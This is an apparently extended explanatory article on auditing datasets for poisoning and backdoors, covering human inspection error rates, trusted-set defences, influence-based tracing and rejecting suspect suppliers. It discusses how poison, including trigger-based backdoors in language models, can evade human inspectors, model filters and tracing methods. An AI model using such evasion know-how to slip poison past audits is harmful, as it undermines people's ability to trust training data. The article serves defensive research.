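The 30% means very little, because someone who flagged 14% of the records at random would have the same chance of flagging a poisoned one. The formula counts any flag on a poisoned record as a find, but a flag is evidence of poisoning only if inspectors flag poisoned records more often than clean ones. If they flag a share s of poisoned records and a share f of clean ones, a flag multiplies the odds that a record is poisoned by s/f, by Bayes' rule. With f at 9.13%, s/f is about 10 for changed labels and 1.5 for changed pictures. If one record in 1,000 is poisoned, about one flagged record in 100 is poisoned when the attack changes labels, and one in 650 when it changes pictures.

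False alarms are a burden even when inspectors are good at spotting poison. Suppose one label in 1,000 is poisoned and the inspectors check 1,000 records. On average, they flag one poisoned record and about 91 clean ones, and someone has to recheck them all. In a clean dataset they would also flag about 91, give or take 18, so they can't detect the attack from the number of flags. A larger attack is easier to confirm because its flags are concentrated in one kind of mistake, such as trucks labelled "deer".

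Deleting every flagged record would not leave a clean dataset either. A tenth of the pictures in Zeng and colleagues' datasets were poisoned. Deleting the flagged ones would reduce the poison to 1.0% of the remaining pictures when the attacker had changed only labels, and to about 9.5% when the attacker had changed only pictures. Even 1% can spoil some defences that rely on a trusted set of clean records.

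### One look or two

When the number of checks is fixed, having a second person inspect a record to reduce missed poison and false alarms leaves another record uninspected. The table compares four ways to use 1,000 checks on a dataset of 100,000 records, 250 of which have poisoned labels. It uses the error rates from Zeng and colleagues' study and assumes that inspectors make mistakes independently.

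| Plan | Records checked | Chance of catching at least one | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at each record | 1,000 | 90% | 91 |
| Two looks, flag if either inspector objects | 500 | 71% | 87 |
| Two looks, flag only if both object | 500 | 65% | 4 |
| One look, then a second at flagged records only | 915 | 86% | 8 |

With a fixed budget, checking each record twice halves the number of records that can be checked, and it is always less likely to catch at least one poisoned record than checking each once. The second check raises the chance of recognising a poisoned record from s to at most 1 − (1 − s)², which is less than 2s, so it doesn't compensate for checking half as many records. The last plan seems the best compromise. It lowers the chance of detection by four percentage points but removes more than nine tenths of the false alarms, leaving about two poisoned records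 among ten flagged ones.

Repeating the check helps little when people cannot see the poison. If two inspectors flag a picture only when both object to it, they catch about 2% of the changed pictures and wrongly flag 0.8% of the clean ones.

Assuming that inspectors make mistakes independently is also optimistic, since a blurred picture is hard for everyone. Zeng and colleagues report averages for the three labellers of each dataset, which do not show how often they missed the same pictures. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated pairs of people who tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items. Treating the pair's joint verdict as the truth left their shared mistakes undetected, and nominal 95% intervals for the share of records in a category contained the true share in only 43% to 82% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

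Their remedy is to have an expert rule on a random sample of the records that both people have labelled. Each record's chance of reaching the expert must be known so that the analysis can weight each correction properly, as in inverse-probability weighting. The intervals then contained the true share about as often as they should. Combining the ordinary labels with the expert's also made the main estimates 10–17% more accurate than using the expert's alone, except in a scenario where the ordinary labels were so noisy that they added almost nothing.

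Chew and Williams recommend sending the expert more of the records on which the two people disagreed, but also some on which they agreed. In a poison audit, the agreements may matter more, because two inspectors will usually both pass a correctly labelled image of a deer even if an attacker has altered the pixels. The expert has to be able to see the alteration, though, because the method treats the expert's verdict as correct and carries over any bias in it.

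### When poison is rare

In Zeng and colleagues' study, one picture in ten was poisoned, so a labeller saw poison regularly. In a real audit, an inspector might check a thousand records without seeing any. Psychologists have found that people searching for something rare often miss it when it appears, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did.

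Training does not remove the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers when 1% of the cases contained one, although people found the same cancers when half of the cases contained one. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), misses rise mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, not because they become worse at distinguishing targets from other things. False alarms usually fall at the same time. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention. If that is right, shorter shifts might help.

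The effect does only modest harm when auditors need to find just one poisoned label. If inspectors missed 30% of the poisoned labels instead of 8%, the chance of catching at least one in the 1% sample would fall from 90% to 83%. The effect would do more harm if the auditors wanted to remove the poison, because the higher miss rate would leave nearly four times as much of it in the checked records.

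Misses may not rise this much. Judging whether a label fits a picture is closer to classification than to searching a cluttered image, and people's judgments in classification tasks depend heavily on whether they are told if they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became stricter about what they counted as belonging to a rare category when they received feedback, and looser when they did not. When novices and experts had to identify immature blood cells, rarity made both groups more reluctant to report them, but only with feedback. Auditors usually can't give feedback, because they don't know which records are poisoned. Their inspectors may therefore miss less poison than the search experiments suggest, but some might flag more and more clean records.

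It is unclear whether a second person helps with rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which double checking reduced the effect and another in which it did not.

They also describe an experiment that removed the effect by asking participants to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect came back in a later study that added a yes-or-no decision about the chosen item. Label auditors might avoid that decision simply by hiding the label, asking the inspector what the picture shows and having a computer compare the answer with the label. The inspector would then have no rare event to watch for. But every mistake by the inspector would raise a flag, and an attack that altered only the picture would still pass.

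### Planting known errors

Airports use a different method to keep screeners alert. Software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags, and the screeners learn straight away that the weapon was not real. Becker and colleagues tested a simple version with 50 students, who had to say whether the letter T was hidden among similar shapes. A T appeared in a tenth of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped the students find it more often in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

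However, the benefit was fairly specific. In a second experiment, participants looked for both a T and an O, and improved most on the letter that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that they directed their attention towards shapes that resembled the planted letter, rather than inspecting more of the display. So in an audit, planted label errors would probably keep inspectors alert to label errors but do little to help them notice odd patterns in the pixels. Planting is also not clearly better than the alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

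More importantly, planted errors let auditors measure s for their own inspectors and data. Auditors can easily create label errors by copying records they have already verified and mislabeling the copies. If an inspector catches 46 of 50, the estimate of s is 92%, with a 95% interval from 81% to 98%. This uses 50 looks from the budget, and the result applies only to errors like the planted ones. Testing with random wrong labels, for example, would overestimate s for an attack that confuses cats with dogs. The auditors also have to remove the copies before training so that the model doesn't learn from the wrong labels.

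### Language models as first inspectors

A language model can read far more records than people can, so auditors might let it inspect everything and use their human checks to correct its mistakes. If the model flags a share s of the bad records and a share f of the good ones, and e is the share of records that are bad, the share it flags overall is

q = se + f(1 − e), so e = (q − f)/(s − f).

For example, suppose the model flags 8% of the records, and human checks indicate that it catches 80% of bad records and flags 5% of good ones. The estimate is then that 4% of the dataset is bad. But if the model's true rate of flagging good records is 6%, only 2.7% of the dataset is bad. The human checks therefore have to measure the model's error rates precisely, which can take more of them than measuring the share of bad records directly.

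Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when this method saves human labels. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged, and used the official answers in place of human verdicts. Only six pairs needed fewer human labels than checking answers at random on 8,000 text questions, and none did on 1,000 questions that included images. Even these results overstate the method's benefit, because they assume free and unlimited model judgements and leave out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate on.

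The best pair, in which GPT-5.5 judged the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, reduced the number of human labels needed by about 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as random checks. When most answers are correct, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, even if it is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once Choi and colleagues included the cost of running the judge, the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55.

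These experiments measured wrong answers, which were common. The method looks hopeless for measuring poison. If one record in 1,000 is poisoned, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate f is as large as the poisoning rate the auditors want to measure. If f is 5%, estimating it with a standard error that small would take about 47,500 human checks of clean records.

Models are more promising for deciding which records people should check. Suppose a model reads all 100,000 records in the earlier example and flags 80% of the 250 poisoned ones and 5% of the rest, or about 5,200 records in total. If people check 1,000 of the flagged records at random, they will see about 39 poisoned ones, compared with two or three in a uniform sample of 1,000 from the whole dataset. About one in 26 of the records they check would be poisoned, instead of one in 400, which should reduce any misses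 due to rarity.

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this division of labour on unintentional errors. A model labelled a dataset, a critic model estimated how likely each label was to be wrong, and people reviewed the most doubtful labels. On most of the six image and text datasets, models trained on the result came within two percentage points of models trained on fully human labels, and the method saved up to 90% of the human work. The best critic was usually a different model from the labeller. Asking the critic to reason step by step improved a measure of how well the method used human checks by up to 22%. The models date from around 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

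The errors in that experiment were a model's own mistakes, which nobody had designed to get past a critic. Using a model to pick records for people to check is another way of ranking them, so an attacker who knows the model may be able to evade it. Draganov and colleagues report that some poisoned text survived filtering by a language model that had been told how the attack worked. As with other rankings, auditors should reserve some human checks for a random sample of the records that the model passed, although those checks can find only poison that people can see.

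## Using the checked records: trusted sets, tracing and rejecting a source

Auditors who check 2,000 of 50,000 records can correct at most 4% of the dataset directly. To protect the rest, they can use the records that passed the check as a trusted set for an automatic defence. If they have found poison, they can also trace the other records behind the same bad behaviour, or reject everything from the same supplier.

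### Trusted sets with a little poison in them

Many automatic defences need examples that are known to be clean. I-BAU, for instance, removes backdoors from a trained model. It adds a possible trigger to some trusted images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them, so that the trigger no longer changes the model's predictions. Zeng and colleagues tested five such defences, first with a clean trusted set and then with some poison in it.

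| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% found | 3.11% found |
| MNTD (finds backdoored models) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
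| MW-Net (trains despite wrong labels) | 20 of 100 | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

One poisoned image made the frequency detector perform much worse than deleting images at random. MW-Net was far more tolerant, keeping more than half of its gain over the undefended accuracy of 70.0% when a fifth of the trusted labels were wrong. Zeng and colleagues think I-BAU is more fragile than Neural Cleanse because it adds the trigger to fewer images, so a few poisoned images can outweigh the ones it adds the trigger to. They report only one level of contamination for each defence, so it is unclear how much poison each can tolerate before it fails.

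After human screening, a heavily poisoned dataset still contains too much poison for the fragile defences. At the error rates in the previous section, screening a dataset that is 10% poison leaves one that is about 1.3% poison if the attacker changed both label and image, and 9.5% if the attacker changed only the image. At 1.3%, a trusted set of 1,000 images would contain about 13 poisoned ones, and eight were enough to defeat I-BAU. A set of 100 for the frequency detector would have a 73% chance of containing at least one poisoned image.

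Repeated inspection is a good way to build a trusted set, where a false alarm means discarding only one candidate, though it is a poor way to detect an attack. If three inspectors must approve each image and they make mistakes independently, poison with a wrong label falls to about 0.02% of the set. A set of 100 images would then have only a 2% chance of containing any, and would take about 380 inspections to assemble. Real inspectors share some of their mistakes, so the actual contamination would be higher. Poison that changes only the image would still make up 8.6% of the set after three inspectors had approved each image.

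Contamination matters less when poison is rare. If one record in 1,000 is poisoned, 100 randomly chosen records have about a 90% chance of all being clean before anyone checks them.

### META-SIFT

META-SIFT, the splitting method that Zeng and colleagues designed to pick a trusted set, relies on the assumption that a model trained on clean records does badly on poisoned ones. Trying every possible split would take far too long, so META-SIFT gives each record i a weight v<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and looks for weights that make

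Σ (1 − v<sub>i</sub>) L(z<sub>i</sub>)

as large as possible, where the model that produces the losses has trained on the records in proportion to their weights. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight set to 1.
2. Take a batch of records and use a small second network to turn each record's loss into a weight. Make a trial update to the model using these weights.
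3. Adjust the second network to increase the sum above, so that records the trial model predicts badly tend to get low weights.
4. Update the model with the new weights and go on to the next batch. Stop after one pass, while most records still have high weights.
5. Repeat the whole process from different random starts. Have each resulting pair of networks weigh randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images.
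6. Average the weights and select the highest-weighted records in each class.

META-SIFT selected 1,000 images without any poison in all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It did the same in nine attacks on each of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it took about eight minutes, compared with seven hours for self-influence. In one test with 5% poison, the frequency detector found 88.5% of the poisoned images with META-SIFT's selection, 89.3% with a guaranteed clean set and 44.9% with a random set.

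META-SIFT is less reliable when it selects more records. Among 39,209 traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean records when the attacker had relabelled one kind of sign as another. When the attacker had changed only the images, its precision stayed high for selections of up to about 2,000.

Auditors might want to confirm the selection by hand, but a small sample can easily miss a few poisoned records. If they check 100 of the 1,000 selected records and find no poison, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 28 of the 1,000 are poisoned. Ruling out eight or more the same way takes about 310 checks. Both figures assume that inspectors can see the poison in any poisoned record they check.

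### Keeping the poisoned examples

Auditors normally leave the poisoned records they find out of the trusted set. Han and colleagues argue that this wastes information. A defence that has only clean examples must treat every unusual record as suspect, whereas a few confirmed poisoned records show where the attack lies in the feature space.

Their method, SAGE, gives each unchecked record a score between 0 and 1. The score is an average of the verdicts on the verified records, with 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean, and each verdict has the weight

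e<sup>τ × similarity</sup>,

where τ controls how strongly the closest examples dominate. Suppose τ is 10 and there are three verified records. A poisoned one has a similarity of 0.9 to the unchecked record, and two clean ones have similarities of 0.8 and 0.5. The score is then 0.72, so the record looks more like poison than not. SAGE has no parameters to fit to the verified set, which avoids the overfitting that would ruin an ordinary classifier trained on a few dozen examples.

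In the three attacks without a trigger, cleaning the data with SAGE kept the attack success rate to at most 5%. Against four backdoor attacks, only one competing method had a significantly lower attack success rate, and it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell below 50%. Han and colleagues also found that spreading the clean examples across the classes mattered more than how many there were. SAGE needs poisoned examples, which ordinary inspectors would probably have missed because all seven attacks kept the labels correct.

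### Tracing from one bad answer

If a model has given a bad answer, auditors can look for the records that pushed it towards that answer by putting the answer in place of the trusted record in the influence formula. They can do the same with a poisoned record they have found.

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) showed that the standard formulas for tracing a prediction back to training data can fail even when the task should be easy. The researchers trained a model to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The model then classified every new zero as an airplane, which it could have learned only from those 150 zeros. But when the researchers used influence functions to find the zeros responsible, the AUPRC was only 0.029, compared with about 0.015 for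 a random order.

The zeros escaped because the model had learned them so well that their gradients were tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its length. Applied to TracIn, this gives

GAS(z, z′) = Σ η<sub>t</sub> ∇L(z′)<sup>T</sup>∇L(z) / (|∇L(z′)| |∇L(z)|),

where the sum runs over the saved checkpoints. Suppose the bad answer has the gradient (1, 0), a poisoned record has (0.01, 0) and a clean record has (0.5, 5). The ordinary products are 0.01 and 0.5, which puts the clean record first. After the division they are 0.1 for the clean record and 1 for the poisoned one. In the experiment with the zeros, the AUPRC rose from 0.309 to 0.977.

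They then used the score to clean datasets after four published attacks, starting from one known target each time. They deleted the most influential records, retrained the model and repeated this until the model got the target right.

| Attack | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success on the target before cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
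| Text, no trigger | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Images, no trigger | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

The procedure continues until the attack's success rate on the known target is zero, so the results for other triggered inputs are more informative. On those inputs, the success rate fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor.

The same ranking could guide human checks. In the image backdoor, the procedure deleted about 131 of the 150 poisoned records and 49 clean ones. People who checked those 180 records could have kept the 49 clean ones. The same number of random checks would have found about three poisoned records.

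Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knew the method. They chose the attack that the method had handled worst and designed the poison to have low influence while still working. The AUPRC fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This is encouraging, but the attacker could only approximate the influence score, using four checkpoints, and memory limits reduced the poison to 40 images. For one pair of classes, the procedure stopped after removing 17.5% of the poison because the target was already classified correctly. Auditors should therefore keep checking down the list after the known target has been corrected.

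The method can also look for the target by computing influence for many inputs and picking out those with an unusual number of highly influential records. The true target ranked 1.16 on average, and 1.28 when the attacker tried to evade the method. Hammoudeh and Lowd expect it to fail if the attack needs very few records, poison makes up about a tenth of the data, or the poisoned records are no more influential than clean ones. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) adds that GAS does worse when the training data are unbalanced.

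### Tracing in language models

Comparing gradient directions may not be enough for language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples, 5% of which had a trigger and a changed answer. They used six existing methods to trace bad answers back to training records. On average, between two and ten of each method's 100 top-ranked records were poisoned, while random selection would have given five. One of the methods, LESS, ignores gradient length, much as GAS does.

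Their own method, RepT, compares records using both the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction in which training would push its state at the start of the answer. Nearly all of the 250 records it ranked highest were poisoned. However, every poisoned prompt began with the same short trigger, so an auditor who had seen one of them could have found the rest with a text search. The main experiments did not include an attacker who knew the method.

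Tracing has become fast enough for large fine-tuning sets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 records in about an hour on eight H100 processors by computing gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. They studied unsafe behaviour that arises without an attacker, when training a model on insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and tried to trace those answers back to the code. The AUC for separating insecure from secure code was 0.865 for one model and 0.604 for another, so how well tracing worked depended heavily on the model.

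They also removed the 20% of a general training set that was most aligned with unsafe answers, about 188,000 records. This reduced the success of an automated method for bypassing safety training by up to 22%. Tracing can therefore require removing more records than it did in the 2022 experiments, where a small group of records caused one clear mistake.

Auditors often have no bad answer to start from. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for one by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. It considers attacks in which requests for one kind of task, such as writing verse, make the model insert the attacker's content. The method ranks 141 tasks by how much the two models' next-word predictions differ. For the top three, it looks for a phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's.

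The method needs no training data, but an auditor who has the data could search it for the phrase or trace the answers that contain it. Sun and colleagues report that detection correlated closely with attack strength across 216 poisoned models, with few false alarms on clean ones. The method works only if its list of tasks includes the one the attacker chose, and it will usually miss an attack that inserts its content in fewer than 60% of answers.

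### Rejecting a source

Auditors may not need a model if they know who supplied each record. They can decide whether to accept a supplier's records much as a factory decides whether to accept a delivery. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a few items from each delivery and accepts it if the number of defects is within a set limit. Otherwise, the buyer sends the delivery back or inspects every item.

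Suppose 100 contributors have each labelled 500 records, and honest ones get 3% of their labels wrong. The auditors check 20 records from each contributor, or 2,000 in all, and flag anyone with at least three wrong labels. An honest contributor has a 1.8% chance of being flagged. An attacker wants to flip 500 labels, which was enough for a fairly reliable backdoor in the FLIP experiments, and can divide them among several accounts. The table assumes the auditors recognise every wrong label.

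| Attacker's accounts | Flips per account | Chance that each is flagged | Flips in flagged accounts, on average | Correct labels lost if the auditors reject flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100% | 500 | 900 |
| 5 | 100 | 86% | 430 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 50 | 48% | 240 | 2,900 |
| 25 | 20 | 15% | 75 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 10 | 7% | 35 | 2,100 |

Correcting only the checked records would remove about 20 flips in every row. Rejecting flagged accounts removes many more when the attacker has only a few accounts, but this advantage nearly disappears when the flips look like ordinary carelessness. A stricter limit helps only a little. If an attacker had 25 accounts, flagging every account with two or more wrong labels would catch about 40% of them, along with 12% of the honest contributors.

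The auditors can avoid losing correct labels by checking a flagged contributor's other 480 records instead of rejecting them. With five hostile accounts, they would flag about six contributors on average and need about 2,900 more checks. That is more than the original audit required, so they should reserve part of the budget for these checks.

If the attacker has many accounts, auditors can group together accounts that share payment details or opened on the same day, since these may belong to one person. They can also group records by type of mistake. In the FLIP attack on trucks, checking all the roughly 6,000 records labelled "deer" would find 1,209 of the 1,500 flips, however many accounts had supplied them. About 290 flips would remain, which may be enough to keep the backdoor partly working.

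Attackers can also exploit the rejection of sources. Someone who posts poisoned comments on a respectable website might get the whole site removed from a corpus. Hammoudeh and Lowd discuss a similar attack on their own procedure, in which planted records cause it to delete too much. They suggest setting a limit on deletions, beyond which people investigate. A similar limit would make sense for rejecting sources.

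In some systems, such as federated learning, contributors train on their own data and send only changes to the model, so auditors can inspect the source but not individual records. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* traces a misclassified input to the contributors responsible for the error.

### Choosing among them

| Use | What auditors need beforehand | Clean data lost |
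|---|---|---|
| Trusted set | Almost no poison in the set, but no knowledge of the attack (SAGE also needs confirmed poison) | Depends on the defence; under 2% with SAGE against attacks without a trigger |
| Tracing | A bad answer or a poisoned record, and a model trained on the data | 0.02% to 0.5% in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests; none if people check the ranked records |
| Rejecting a source | Reliable information about who supplied each record, and a rough natural error rate | 2% to 6% in the example; none if people check the whole source |

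Until auditors find poison, a trusted set is usually the most practical use of the records that passed. Once they find a poisoned record, it makes sense to check other records from the same supplier first, since this takes no computation and a few dozen checks will show whether the supplier is badly contaminated. If those records look normal, the attacker may have spread the poison over many accounts, and tracing is more likely to find the rest because it does not depend on who supplied them.
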